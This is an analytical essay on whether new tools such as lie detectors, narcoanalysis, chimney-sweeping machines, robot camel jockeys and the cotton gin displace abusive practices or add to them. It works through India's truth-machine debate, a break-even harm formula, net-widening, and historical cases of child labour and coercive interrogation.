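# Do new AI tools replace abusive practices or add to them?

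## What does it mean to say that a tool replaces an abuse?

Police forces, governments and technology companies often defend a new tool by arguing that it will replace something worse. Supporters have made this case for lie detectors, Tasers, ankle monitors, predictive policing software and AI systems that screen violent images. Such a case is a substitution argument. It can fail even when everyone agrees that the worse practice is terrible, because the tool may not replace that practice.

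In India, the claim of replacement was unusually explicit. Police there had used lie detectors since the 1970s, and in the 1990s and 2000s forensic psychologists added brain scans and narcoanalysis (questioning a suspect under sodium pentothal, the "truth serum"). In *The Truth Machines*, the political scientist Jinee Lokaneeta describes how police and psychologists presented these techniques as a shift away from physical torture, and how most state high courts accepted that reasoning. According to The India Forum's *The Use and Abuse of Forensics*, government committees on police reform had long expected torture to disappear once scientific interrogation arrived. In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, the Supreme Court's judgment of May 2010, Chief Justice K.G. Balakrishnan recorded the argument that the tests were "a softer alternative" to "third degree methods", the usual Indian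 term for police torture.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. The old practice exists, and it is worse than the new tool.
2. The old practice would continue without the tool.
3. The tool will displace the old practice.
4. No better means of ending the old practice, such as an enforced ban, is available.

The argument can be stated with only the first of these explicit: torture is dreadful, a lie detector is milder, so we should use the lie detector. But it depends at least as much on the other three.

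A tool can replace torture only if police do in fact torture. Otherwise it only adds its own harm. Few people doubt that police in India torture. In a survey of 8,276 police personnel for Common Cause's *Status of Policing in India Report 2025* (2025), 30% said that third-degree methods are justified against people accused of serious crimes. That figure measures attitudes, and counts of the abuse itself are poor. For 2020, two official bodies reported 76 and 90 deaths in custody, and a civil society group reported 111. Whether the tests are milder than torture is more open to dispute. Balakrishnan held that forcing them on someone is itself cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, since an intrusion into a person's mind also offends against dignity. One can agree and still think a beating is worse. But the case for the tool weakens as the two harms become more equal, and if they are equally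 bad, even complete replacement achieves nothing.

The claim that the abuse would otherwise continue is harder to check, because it is about what would happen if nobody adopted the tool. If courts or commanders are already ending the abuse, a tool introduced midway will be credited with a decline it did not cause. Much of the evidence that the abuse would continue also comes from people close to it. When Lokaneeta asked a retired officer in Bangalore and his colleagues whether the police would return to older methods if they cut back on narcoanalysis, they thought the police would. They know the job, so their forecast deserves some weight, but it concerns their own force, which could prove it wrong by obeying the law. A judge may have to take such a forecast as a fact, but a police chief has some control over whether the beatings go on.

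Even if the abuse is real and lasting, the tool may leave it unchanged, in which case suspects bear the harms of both. The tool may also make the abuse more common. These failures are different enough that the next part names them separately.

Defenders most often leave unsaid the premise about better means. Showing that a tool is better than doing nothing does not show that anyone should adopt it if a third option is better than both. Balakrishnan made this point in 2010, when he called the replacement argument "circular" because it swaps one form of improper behaviour for another. He preferred human rights training, adequate resources for investigators and stronger accountability. "Circular" seems to me the wrong word, because trading a grave wrong for a lesser one can be a gain. His remedies are the stronger objection, because they imply that the tests and the beatings are not the only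 options.

A defender of the tests can answer that those remedies exist mostly on paper. Common Cause found that between 2018 and 2022 the authorities registered cases against officers in only 10% of reported deaths in police custody, and that no court convicted anyone. A ban that nobody enforces is not an alternative to the tool. But it does count as one if a government could enforce it and chooses not to, at least when the same government is asking for the tool. So whether anything better is available depends on who is asking, and a legislature, a police chief and a charity with no power over either may properly give different answers.

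### What can happen to the old practice

Suppose a police force that would otherwise beat 1,000 suspects in the coming year buys a lie detector. Displacement is the reduction in beatings that the machine causes. The table lists the possible results and the number of beatings displaced in each.

| Outcome | What the officers do | Beatings displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | They test suspects and beat nobody | 1,000 |
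| Partial displacement | They test suspects and beat 600 | 400 |
| Addition | They test suspects and still beat 1,000 | 0 |
| Complement | They take each failed test as a reason for a beating, and beat 1,100 | −100 |
| Relocation | They beat 600 in police stations and 400 in private houses where nobody keeps a count | 0, though the records suggest 400 |

The comparison throughout is with the counterfactual, the 1,000 beatings that would have happened without the machine. Last year's total is a poor substitute. If the force beat 1,200 people last year and the number was already falling, a before-and-after comparison in the partial displacement case would show 600 fewer beatings, of which the machine prevented only 400.

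There are reports or fears of each of the unwelcome outcomes in Indian interrogation. In *Police Torture & The Truth Machines Of India*, Lokaneeta (2020) writes that police used the tests alongside physical torture in suspected terrorism and Maoist cases, which is addition. Balakrishnan worried that the tests could complement abuse, since a result that seemed to confirm an officer's suspicion could expose a person in custody to targeted physical abuse. Relocation can change the form of abuse as well as its place. Lokaneeta cites Arun Ferreira, a former detainee, who described officers choosing methods that left no visible marks, ostensibly in response to human rights scrutiny. An inspector who checked only for bruises would have wrongly recorded an improvement.

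Balakrishnan also expected investigators to rely on the tests instead of investigating thoroughly. In that case the tool replaces ordinary detective work, which was better than the tool.

### Counting the harm

Partial displacement is the awkward case, because some people are spared and others bear a new harm. Research on drugs and tobacco has dealt with the same difficulty for decades under the name of harm reduction. In the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy, a harm reduction policy is one that accepts that the bad behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total damage. The chapter takes its central formula from the drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter:

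Total harm = harmfulness per use × intensity per user × prevalence of use

The formula is useful because its three parts can change in opposite directions. A safer product may attract new users or lead existing ones to use more of it, so total harm can rise even though each use does less damage.

A substitution argument involves two practices, so the sum has two parts. Let Q be the number of times people use the new tool and h the average harm of each use. Let D be the number of old acts that the tool displaces and H the average harm of each of those. If there would have been A old acts without the tool, total harm without it is HA. With the tool, the total is hQ + H(A − D). Subtracting one from the other gives

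change in harm = hQ − HD

The tool reduces harm overall when HD is greater than hQ, that is, when D/Q is greater than h/H. The displacement rate, D/Q, is the number of old acts prevented per use of the tool. The break-even rate, h/H, is the displacement rate at which gains and losses cancel.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that police run 10,000 tests, each doing 1 unit of harm, and that a beating does 50. The tests add 10,000 units of harm, so they must prevent 200 beatings to offset it, a displacement rate of 2%. If they prevent only 100, harm rises by 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000. If they work as a complement and cause 20 extra beatings, D is −20 and harm rises by 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

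Showing that a test is milder than a beating (h is less than H) settles the matter only if every test replaces one beating. With one-for-one replacement, the tests in this example would cut harm by 490,000 units, which is why the argument sounds so strong. The break-even rate of 2% is a low bar, since 49 of every 50 tests could be useless and the tool would still break even. But the more tests the force runs, the more beatings it must prevent to break even, and the imaginary force has only 1,000 to prevent, worth 50,000 units. Once it runs more than 50,000 tests a year, even ending beatings completely would not offset the harm of the tests.

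Break-even estimates of this kind exist for real products. Snus, a moist tobacco held under the lip, is far less dangerous than cigarettes. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling study in which 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one smoker who switched to it. The break-even rate is therefore one switch for every 14 to 25 new users, or 4% to 7%.

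### What the sum leaves out

The values of h and H are guesses. Nobody has a scale that covers both a forced injection and a beating, and reasonable people will differ by large factors. If h in the example could be anything from 0.5 to 2, and H anything from 20 to 100, the break-even rate runs from 0.5% to 10%, or from 50 displaced beatings to 1,000. H also has to be the harm of the acts that the tool displaces. If officers stop slapping suspects but keep the worst treatment for the cases they care about most, using the average harm of all the old abuse will overstate the tool's benefit.

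The harms may also fall on different people. Car safety is a mild example. The National Academies describe research finding that air bags cut automobile deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%, while deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car rose, which fits the idea that safer cars encourage less careful driving. Deaths fell overall, but some of the people put at greater risk got no benefit. In the interrogation example, 200 people escape a beating, and up to 9,800 others undergo a test without being spared any abuse. Many of them may be people the police would otherwise have left alone, an effect criminologists call net-widening.

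Philosophers call this worry the separateness of persons. It is prudent for me to accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse one later, since I am the one who benefits. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society. Robert Nozick argued that someone used for another person's benefit gets no balancing good in return, and "his is the only life he has". On this view, the net figure of hQ − HD hides a trade that the losers never agreed to. The objection loses its force when the same people bear the harm and get the benefit, as when a suspect who would certainly have been beaten is tested instead. It is strongest when the tool is used most widely on people who would not have suffered the old abuse.

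Defenders of adding up, such as Richard Chappell and his co-authors in *Separateness of Persons*, reply that the person whom the sacrifice would save also has only one life, and that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts some uncompensated costs. They add that weighing two people's interests does not make the people interchangeable, because the loser's harm is still regrettable even when the choice was right. Chappell later went further, arguing in *Separate people have independent value* that a view fully respects separate persons only if it counts five deaths by torture as five times as bad as one.

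Refusing to add up harms across people does not always count against the tool, either. T.M. Scanlon imagined a man in severe pain in a television transmitter room, whom rescuers can free only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most of us would rescue him however large the audience. If small losses to many people can never outweigh a grave harm to one, then the tests are worth having even when they prevent only 100 beatings, although adding up the harms and benefits gave a total of 5,000 units against them. Derek Parfit replied to Scanlon with a different case. Suppose that for each member of a community of just over a million people, we can give either that person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. Always choosing the year gives each person one more year, while always choosing the minutes gives each about two, because a year is roughly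 half a million minutes. A rule that ignores small harms does the same kind of damage when a government applies it to one tool after another and the small intrusions all fall on the same population.

Other critics hold that some wrongs cannot be traded off against anything. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* bars states from invoking war, political instability or any other emergency to justify torture, and requires them to take effective measures to prevent it. If the tool is itself a prohibited form of treatment, no displacement rate can justify it, which is close to Balakrishnan's reasoning about forced tests. If the tool is merely intrusive, the prohibition does not rule it out, but a government still cannot present an end to torture as a favour the public must repay, because it was already obliged to end torture.

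An estimate is still needed. A court that forbids a tool on principle also decides what happens to anyone the tool would have spared, and it should want to know how many such people there are, if any. The break-even rate makes this easier because it does not require an exact value for D. One works out how much displacement the tool would need to break even and asks whether that much is believable. American regulators do something similar under Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on regulatory analysis, which calls for a threshold or "break-even" calculation when agencies cannot put numbers on important effects. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the government rescinded a 2023 revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, which contains that instruction.

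When the estimate is close, someone has to decide which mistake is worse. The National Academies advise giving more weight to the error of accepting a product that does not reduce harm than to the error of rejecting one that does. This advice applies fairly well to police tools. If a police force wrongly accepts a tool, torture continues alongside it while the public thinks the problem is solved, whereas after a wrong rejection everybody can still see the problem. This caution leaves suspects without the protection a working tool would have given them in the meantime, so the case for it weakens as the evidence that the tool replaces torture improves.

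## Why would a tool displace an abuse, and why might it not?

A break-even rate is useful only when compared with a realistic guess at how many acts of the older abuse the tool will prevent. That guess depends on why people commit the abuse.

### The case for displacement

Much abuse is a means to an end. An interrogator beats a suspect to get information, and a nineteenth-century master chimney sweep sent a child up a flue to clear the soot. If a tool gets such people the same result with less trouble, they can give up the abuse without any change of heart, which is the most attractive feature of the substitution argument.

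Abuse is also worse for the abuser than it first appears. A beating takes time, can produce a false confession that wastes more time, and can end in a death, a lawsuit or a riot. Even officials who don't care about suspects want to avoid those outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beating takes an officer 2 hours and carries a 1% chance of a scandal that would be as bad for him as 1,000 hours of work. On average, the beating is then as bad for him as 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 12 hours of work. If a lie detector test gets the same information in 5 hours, a selfish officer will switch.

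The argument is weakest in its assumption about the chance of a scandal. If that chance is only 0.1%, the officer expects a beating to take 2 + 1 = 3 hours of his time, and he goes on beating people. He switches to the lie detector only when the chance rises above 0.3%, even though the machine itself has not changed. The lack of convictions that Common Cause found in India therefore matters to the case for truth machines, because it suggests that the risk is very low. The officer's calculation also leaves out the victim's pain, so he may choose a practice that saves him time even though it is terrible overall.

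Officers are most likely to switch to a tool where abuse is already risky for them, but abuse is also most likely to be declining in those places anyway. This makes it harder for a tool's defenders to show that the tool caused the decline.

### Why displacement can fail

The calculation assumes that the tool and the abuse serve the same purpose. But police may also beat people to punish them, frighten a neighbourhood or extract a bribe, and a lie detector doesn't help with those aims. If these are the main motives, abuse will continue at about its old level. If motives are mixed, beatings should fall in unsolved cases, where police want information, and stay level among people they have no questions for. Someone who looked only at the total would see a small fall and could easily conclude that the tool was badly designed.

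Better information can also reduce the effort that abuse takes. Suppose that one detainee in 20 knows where a weapon is hidden, that each beating takes an officer 1 hour, and that finding a weapon is worth 10 hours to him. If he cannot tell the detainees apart, he would spend 20 hours on beatings for each weapon he found, so he beats no one. If a surveillance tool picks out a group in which one in 4 knows, he would spend only 4 hours, so he starts beating people. But an officer who valued the weapon at 30 hours would have beaten all 20 anyway, and the same tool reduces his victims to 4. So the tool can reduce abuse where it was indiscriminate and start it where it had taken too much time. In both cases, a growing share of victims will be people the tool has flagged, and the abuse will come soon after the flag. The same question arises when governments use digital surveillance to identify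 dissidents.

A tool can also lower the rate of abuse but increase the number of cases, through a scale effect. Suppose an agency reviews 100 households a year by hand and follows 10% of its reviews with coercion, such as a forced search, which makes 10 cases. It then buys software that makes reviews cheaper, carries out 1,500 a year, and follows only 2% with coercion, which makes 30 cases. The total has tripled even though the rate is a fifth of what it was. At the new rate, the total exceeds its old level once the agency carries out more than 500 reviews. If the agency would still have had 10 cases without the software, displacement is 10 − 30 = −20 cases, and the displacement rate is −20/1,500, or about −1.3%.

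The agency could truthfully announce an 80% fall in the rate of coercion, and it might even have treated its original targets better. Suppose the 100 households it would have reviewed anyway now face coercion 5% of the time, or 5 cases instead of 10. The other 25 cases then come from 1,400 households that it would have left alone. An evaluator who followed only the original 100 would conclude that the software had halved the abuse. To detect a falling rate alongside a rising total, an evaluator needs both figures, and also needs to know who the new people are.

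In that example the newcomers suffer because the old practice reaches them. Net-widening can also harm people the old practice never reaches, because the milder measure is itself a burden. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described this in *The Punitive City* (1979), which discussed the alternatives to prison that Britain and the United States were then introducing. Police who caught a teenager used to either let him go, perhaps with a warning, or start formal proceedings. "Diversion" schemes, meant to keep young people out of court, also let officers refer him to a programme, and they could do this with teenagers they would once have sent home. Cohen called this widening the net. He used "thinning the mesh" for more intervention against people already in the system, such as an offender who would once have paid a fine and now had to do community service.

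Cohen cited a survey of eleven Californian diversion projects in which only 51% of the young people avoided the justice system. The rest got more processing than they would have otherwise. He also cited an English study which found that only half of the offenders on community service orders would otherwise have gone into custody. These displacement rates of about 50% are less damning than Cohen makes them sound. If a community service order does less than half the harm of a spell in prison, a 50% displacement rate is enough to reduce total harm.

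Cohen's case is stronger on what happens once people are in a programme. Someone who breaks its rules, for example by missing a therapy group, can end up in custody for that alone. Some people who seemed to have escaped custody therefore return to it, and others who were never at risk of it enter for the first time. Cohen also quoted a national assessment of American juvenile corrections, which found that the number of young people locked up generally rose with the number of community facilities. This is only a correlation, as a rise in youth crime could have caused both increases.

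In net-widening, use of the new practice rises by more than use of the old one falls, so more people in total are under some kind of control. The people added tend to have committed milder offences than those who used to get the harsher treatment. The same test applies to electronic tags, which supporters often present as an alternative to jail.

A new tool can also lend the old practice legitimacy. Cohen thought that gentle labels hid a good deal of coercion. One of his examples was a unit for 50 offenders at Fort Des Moines, which had no bars or fences. It had one staff member for every two residents. Staff counted the residents every hour, and those who failed to maintain "a significant level of performance" went back to jail. Cohen judged this at least as intense as most maximum security prisons, which seems an exaggeration, since the residents went out to ordinary jobs. But he also pointed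 out that legal rights get less attention in places with low visibility. In another of his examples, a sixteen-year-old in Illinois had a contract with his parents that required him to cut two inches off his hair if he broke his curfew too often, a penalty that a court would have had trouble imposing.

When a tool covers up abuse in this way, complaints, inspections and prosecutions should drop, while independent evidence such as hospital records or confidential interviews with detainees shows no improvement. Many official counts of abuse rely on complaints, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that the tool has reduced abuse.

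### Climbing boys

In February 1803, London philanthropists founded the Society for Superseding the Necessity of Climbing Boys, whose name implies that a substitute could end the need to send boys up chimneys. Master sweeps sent children, most of them between six and eight, up flues as narrow as nine inches square. Some suffocated there, and others developed cancer from the soot as adults. London had 200 masters with 500 apprentices in about 1803, according to evidence to Parliament reprinted in the journalist Henry Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* (1851). An Act of 1788 had already set a minimum age of eight, but according to UK Parliament's history, the authorities never enforced it.

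In its report for 1837, the Society for Superseding Climbing Boys recalled that its founders had expected only to have to offer a prize for a machine that could sweep chimneys, and that the trade would then adopt it at once. A machine arrived quickly. *The Climbing Boy Campaigns in Britain, c. 1770-1840* (van Manen, 2010) reports that ten people were using mechanical brushes with the Society's approval in 1804, and that in 1805 the Society of Arts gave the carpenter George Smart a gold medal for a brush on hollow rods.

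The machine also worked. In a trial at the Bank of England in 1836, boys swept five chimneys and a later model of the machine swept six, and then they swapped. The boys got another 19 quarts of soot out of the machine's six chimneys, about 3 quarts each, while the machine got another 41.5 quarts out of the boys' five, about 8 each. The Bank dismissed its old sweep.

The master sweeps had good reasons to dislike the sweeping machine. According to the Society, they saw that it cleaned chimneys so well that they would need sweeping less often, and that they would have to pay men to work it, whereas climbing boys earned no wages. The Society gave away many machines, and the sweeps misused them to turn customers against the new method. In Stratford-on-Avon, a campaigner complained that the town's only sweep was using the machine in addition to boys, not in place of them. The Mayor's wife in Bath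 reported that machine owners there and in Bristol promised to give up boys but mostly went on using them.

By 1821 the Society was supporting 39 machine users. It later stopped supplying the trade, and the number fell to two. Campaigners had been turning to newcomers with no boys to protect since 1809, according to the history of the prize by the RSA (today's name for the Society of Arts). That was difficult too, because many householders felt loyal to their local sweep. Van Manen's records cover 25 places where campaigners tried to introduce machines in 1828 and 1829. In nine, campaigners formed successful partnerships with established sweeps, and in five, outsiders built up a business. In another seven, campaigners had to take misused machines away from sweeps, and in four, local pressure forced them to hand the machines over to sweeps. In the year before its 1837 report, the Society's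 agents swept 22,193 chimneys in London. The city had more than two million chimneys by 1861, so the machine's share was probably a few percent at most.

In 1840 Parliament barred anyone under 21 from climbing chimneys, but the results varied enormously from place to place. Lord Shaftesbury, who led the campaign against the practice in the House of Lords, said in 1853 that London no longer had any climbing boys. In April 1854 he told the Lords that 4,000 children still did the work elsewhere, and that the system had become "in many respects actually worse". In 1864 he said climbing was extinct in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Bath and Leicester, but "very largely on the increase" in the provinces generally. All three statements are in Hansard, the official report of debates in Parliament. Shaftesbury was arguing for new legislation and had reason to stress both London's success and the horrors elsewhere,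 but his 1864 speech drew on a commission that had heard 63 witnesses, 33 of them master sweeps.

The same machine was available in all these places, and the same Act applied throughout England. Shaftesbury attributed the difference to the people who were supposed to obey and enforce the law. He thought most master sweeps by then wanted climbing to end, a kinder view than the Society's in 1837, and he blamed wealthy householders who would not let a machine into the house. Magistrates demanded evidence that prosecutors could rarely produce. One sweep testified that he had lost work even at magistrates' houses because he refused to use boys. Some masters may have moved their boys out of London, which would explain part of the city's improvement, but the evidence does not show whether they did.

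Parliament passed another Act in 1864, but magistrates still would not convict. When a peer raised the death of a climbing boy some years later, the government's spokesman agreed with him that the existing law was strong enough, as Hansard shows. The Act of 1875 followed the death of eleven-year-old George Brewster, who according to the London Museum's *Chimney sweeps' soot-stained past* was the last climbing boy to die from the work. It required every sweep to have a certificate from the local chief officer of police, as Education in the UK's *Chimney Sweepers Act 1875* explains. Sweeps with a friendly magistrate had had little to fear until then, but now their right to trade depended on the police.

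The machine alone achieved little between 1803 and 1840. The best argument for it, and the RSA's view, is that it made a ban possible. While people believed that only a child could clean a crooked flue, abolition seemed to mean house fires. But the German states, where guilds controlled the trade, managed without climbing boys, so the practice was never a technical necessity. The machine's limits could also serve as an excuse for delay. After official trials, the director of the government's Board of Works concluded that it could safely sweep 99 flues in 100, but that banning boys was "at present impracticable". The few flues it couldn't sweep became a reason to keep using children in all the others. Yet householders could adapt a difficult chimney by adding a small door for the brush, and the Society had paid an average of 14 shillings and 7½ pence for each door.

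### Camel jockeys

Children rode in camel races in the Gulf states for decades because owners wanted the lightest possible riders. Traffickers brought boys as young as three from countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sudan, and trainers often underfed them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) banned underage jockeys in 2002, before any substitute existed. Human Trafficking Search's *Camel Jockeys in the UAE* reports that most human rights groups believed owners were still using foreign children in most races. PBS (2003) also found that the government's account of its progress conflicted strongly with what outside organisations had reported.

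In 2004, engineers developed robot jockeys, small remote-controlled devices that sit on the camel and work a whip. The UAE passed a tougher law in 2005 that barred anyone under 18 from racing. Qatar also banned human jockeys in favour of robots. They have since become common across the region, including at Saudi Arabia's AlUla Camel Cup in 2023 and 2024.

The ban did not end the use of children immediately. Anti-Slavery International's *Ten year olds forced to risk lives racing camels in UAE* (2010) published photographs of children racing at the Sweihan track in Abu Dhabi. It counted 12 races with riders under 18 on 9 February 2010, at a festival named after a member of the emirate's ruling family. Kerr (2010), in *UAE camel racers defy ban on child jockeys*, reported that the boys spoke South Asian languages. According to CRIN (2010), a children's rights network, the penalty was three years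 in prison, a fine of at least 50,000 dirhams (about $13,600), or both. The penalty was heavy, but anyone willing to race children in front of spectators presumably did not expect to face it.

Evidence from later years is thinner. ADHRB's *South Asian Children Reportedly Trafficked for UAE Camel Races* (2016) relayed a report that trafficking for the races was still common, and that at least half of the children came from West Bengal. Because ADHRB is an advocacy group passing on someone else's findings, this is weaker evidence than photographs of a particular day. Not every child who races camels is a victim, either. At the Asian Youth Games in Bahrain in October 2025, boys and girls raced over 500 metres for their national teams. Nobody can work out a displacement rate without a count of trafficked jockeys before and after 2005. The most reasonable reading is that the replacement was large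 but incomplete, and that owners who still use children may now do so on private tracks where nobody takes photographs.

The 2002 ban had failed, but the 2005 law came during sustained international pressure, which gave the UAE more reason to enforce it. The robot was introduced at the same time, so either the robot or the pressure could explain much of the later success.

### The cotton gin

Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, in 1793 and patented it in 1794. Planters bought gins to make money, not to end slavery, so this case tests whether a labour-saving tool displaces an abuse when nobody has promised that it will. Short-staple cotton grows inland, but its seeds were so slow to remove by hand that American cotton farming had mostly stayed near the coast. One might have expected a machine that saved so much labour to reduce the demand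 for enslaved workers.

Planters responded to the cotton gin by growing more cotton instead of using fewer enslaved workers. If cleaning took half of the labour in each bale and the gin cut that to almost nothing, a bale needed about half as many hours as before. A planter who sold more than twice as many bales would then need more enslaved workers. American cotton output grew well over a hundredfold between 1790 and 1860. The gin removed the bottleneck in cleaning, but people still planted, hoed and picked the crop by hand, so every extra field needed more workers. The gin therefore complemented slavery through the scale effect.

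The spread of slavery into new cotton land is better evidence that the cotton gin helped expand slavery than the growth in the number of enslaved people. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860, but the free population grew faster, and the enslaved share of the total fell from about 18% to 13%. Mississippi, which the United States took over from Spain in the 1790s, became a centre of inland cotton, and by the Civil War it had the third-largest enslaved population in the Confederacy, after Virginia and Georgia. Early laws in the Mississippi Territory prohibited bringing in enslaved people from other regions, but wealthy planters who wanted more workers got the restrictions relaxed. Demand from British textile mills and the American government's opening of new land also contributed, but short-staple cotton would have been much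 less profitable without a quick way to clean it.

The Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment ended American slavery in 1865. A machine that could replace people picking cotton did not become commercially successful until the 1940s, so waiting for technology to make slavery unprofitable would have taken about eighty years longer.

### What differed

In both cases where children stopped doing the work, a ban mattered but was not enough on its own. The 1840 Act got boys out of London's chimneys but failed in much of the country, and the UAE's 2002 ban seems to have changed little. In the officer's calculation described earlier, a ban deters abuse only as much as the abuser fears it. A substitute makes the law easier to obey, so it should also make enforcement easier, because fewer people have a strong reason to resist. That may be why the 2005 law did better than the 2002 ban.

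The price that matters is the one paid by the person who decides whether to use the substitute. Chimney-sweeping machines were cheap, but a paid man had to work them, while the alternative was an unpaid child whose parents might sell him for a small yearly sum. Some householders would not pay even for a soot door. By contrast, camel owners tend to be rich, and a robot does not have to be fed or smuggled across a border as a child jockey does.

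Profit explains much of the resistance. The Society first asked people who would lose income by adopting the machine, and they sabotaged it. The campaign did better with newcomers who had no boys. Camel owners could keep their animals, races and prizes after switching to robots. They care about beating other owners, so nobody is at a disadvantage if everyone uses robots. But an owner who secretly keeps a skilled child rider may gain an edge, which gives the others a reason to cheat too, or to report him. Planters could profit from the gin while keeping enslaved workers, because each made the other more valuable.

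The three activities also differed greatly in how much they could grow. London had a limited number of chimneys, and a machine that cleaned them better meant fewer visits. The racing calendar limits the number of jockeys. The world market took almost all the cotton planters could grow, so cheaper processing led to far more slavery. Police checks and official reviews are probably more like cotton than chimneys, because an agency that can check people cheaply will seldom run out of people to check.

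## Did lie detectors and forensic science replace coercive interrogation?

In the early 1920s August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, wanted detectives to stop beating confessions out of suspects and hoped a machine could get at the truth instead. Americans called the beatings and the relentless questioning that went with them the "third degree". *The Cutting Edge of Confession Evidence*, a law review article, lists rubber hoses, sandbags, kicks and cigar burns among the methods. The historian Ken Alder told WTTW (2023), a Chicago broadcaster, that police reform was the immediate reason the lie detector began in the United States.

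Vollmer was right about the abuse. In 1931 a national commission under the former attorney general George Wickersham published a 347-page report on police lawlessness. *The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's Report on Lawlessness* (Bradsher, 2021) recounts that the commission's investigators found police across the country using violence, threats and illegal detention to get confessions. No government body of such standing had documented the practice before.

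### A machine for getting confessions

A polygraph records pulse, blood pressure, breathing and sweat while an examiner asks questions. The theory is that lying makes people anxious and that the anxiety shows in the body. But an innocent suspect may also be frightened, angry or embarrassed, and the recordings cannot distinguish these feelings from the anxiety of lying.

Two of Vollmer's followers developed the polygraph and quarreled over its purpose. John Larson, a policeman with a PhD in physiology, hoped to study deceit and perhaps cure it. Leonarde Keeler, who had worked with Larson while still at high school, adapted the machine to get confessions. According to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*, Keeler introduced a test meant to convince the suspect that the machine never failed. The suspect picked a playing card and denied everything the examiner asked about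 it. The examiner then named the card, using a marked deck to make sure of the answer.

In an essay for the website Rorotoko, Alder describes surveys of lie detector use from the 1930s. When Keeler and his disciples accused people of lying, 60% confessed. The Indiana State Police, whose examiner had trained under Larson, who forbade bluffing, got confessions from only 6%. The suspects may have differed too, and a single examiner is a small sample. Still, a tenfold gap between people using much the same equipment suggests that bluffing produced most of the confessions, and nobody knows how many of the confessions were true.

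The courts gave police a reason to prefer Keeler's approach. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected lie detector evidence in *Frye v. United States* because scientists had not generally accepted the technique (Ross, 2022, *To Tell the Truth*). A failed test was therefore of little use to a prosecutor, but a confession that followed one was very useful. Larson lost faith in the machine and came to describe the way police often used it as "nothing more than a psychological third degree".

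That was a harsh verdict from someone who knew what the physical third degree was like. A man frightened by a polygraph is better off than a man with broken ribs, so if the polygraph did replace beatings, Vollmer's project succeeded, even counting Keeler's tricks.

### What ended the beatings in America

Police largely gave up the third degree. In *Interrogation and Confessions*, Leo dates the decline to the 1930s and 1940s and writes that police turned first to the polygraph and then to purely psychological methods. In *Interrogation*, Costanzo and Leo (2009) describe physical abuse as now rare.

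The polygraph may therefore deserve some of the credit, but other changes happened at the same time. Bradsher credits the Wickersham report with spurring police reform in many cities during the 1930s. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Mississippi* that states could not convict people on confessions obtained by violence. Deputies in that case had whipped Black farm workers until they confessed. For the officer described earlier, beatings became riskier just as an alternative became available, and either change could have made him switch. *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 ruling that requires police to warn suspects of their rights, came too late to explain a decline that began three decades earlier. In *Miranda's Revenge*, Leo makes the more modest claim that the ruling was partly responsible for the fall in coercion over the century as a whole.

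Comparing police forces might separate these causes. The polygraph was almost unknown in Europe, and American forces adopted it at different times, so a historian could check whether beatings fell faster where police had the machine. Nobody seems to have done so. Even the timing of the decline is uncertain, because much of the evidence concerns what manuals and reformers told police to do. *The Greatest Thrill I Get is When I Hear a Criminal Say* (Adler, 2016) singles out Marilynn Johnson's history of New York as a notable exception because she also examined how police behaved. Johnson found a decline in the 1930s.

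Adler studies New Orleans, where the new methods had not replaced coercive interrogation. In May 1938, two policemen there took Loyd Washington, a Black cook, from his restaurant kitchen to question him about a murder in Mississippi twenty years earlier. He said he had been in the army at the time. A detective knocked out five of his teeth and broke a rib. Other officers stopped the beating only to give him a chance to confess, and it resumed when he refused. A local newspaper later reported that he was the wrong man.

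Where force did decline, the interrogation method that spread furthest drew a good deal on the polygraph. John Reid, a former Chicago policeman who had refined its questioning technique, wrote the leading American interrogation manual with Fred Inbau, first published in 1942. Detectives trained in the Reid method look for signs of lying in a suspect's posture, eye contact and answers, on the polygraph's theory that liars betray their anxiety. If they decide he is lying, they accuse him repeatedly, cut off his denials and suggest that confessing will make things easier. They may also lie about the evidence. Leo reports that people without training can tell lies from truth 54% of the time, and that police do only slightly better than chance but are much more confident. Leo's *From coercion to deception* opens with the sociologist Gary Marx's remark that restricting coercion makes police deceive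 more.

Polygraphs were also used on many people whom police would not have beaten. By the 1970s employers were using them more than criminal investigators were. One Dallas firm tested 42,000 job applicants in 1964, and Alder puts the national peak at about two million tests a year. If a beating does 50 times the harm of a test, as in the invented figures used earlier, two million tests a year would have to prevent 40,000 beatings to offset their own harm. The tests on job applicants could not prevent any. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from requiring polygraphs but exempted the government. In 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were still using them to look for staff who leaked to reporters.

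### India's truth machines

Indian police made a similar promise about the polygraph, narcoanalysis and brain scans. Narcoanalysis involves injecting a person with sodium pentothal. The brain scans use electrodes on the scalp to pick up responses that supposedly show whether someone recognises a detail of the crime.

These techniques spread as torture was becoming an embarrassment. India created a National Human Rights Commission in 1993, the Supreme Court laid down safeguards for arrested people in 1996, and the government signed the Convention against Torture in 1997 but has not ratified it. Lokaneeta argues that this pressure made investigators turn to science. Equipment makers also had a commercial interest, as Sinha (2021) points out in a review of her book, and forensic psychologists had careers to build.

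But the law still rewarded police for making suspects talk. Indian courts do not accept confessions made to police officers, but section 27 of the Evidence Act of 1872 let them accept objects that police found because of what a suspect said, such as a stolen necklace. The law that replaced the Act in 2024 has the same rule. A senior officer in Mumbai told Lokaneeta that everyone involved, including the judge, knows that suspects never lead police to such objects voluntarily. Police forces also compete over how much stolen property they recover. A polygraph cannot lead an officer to a necklace unless the suspect says where it is, so police still have a reason to beat suspects.

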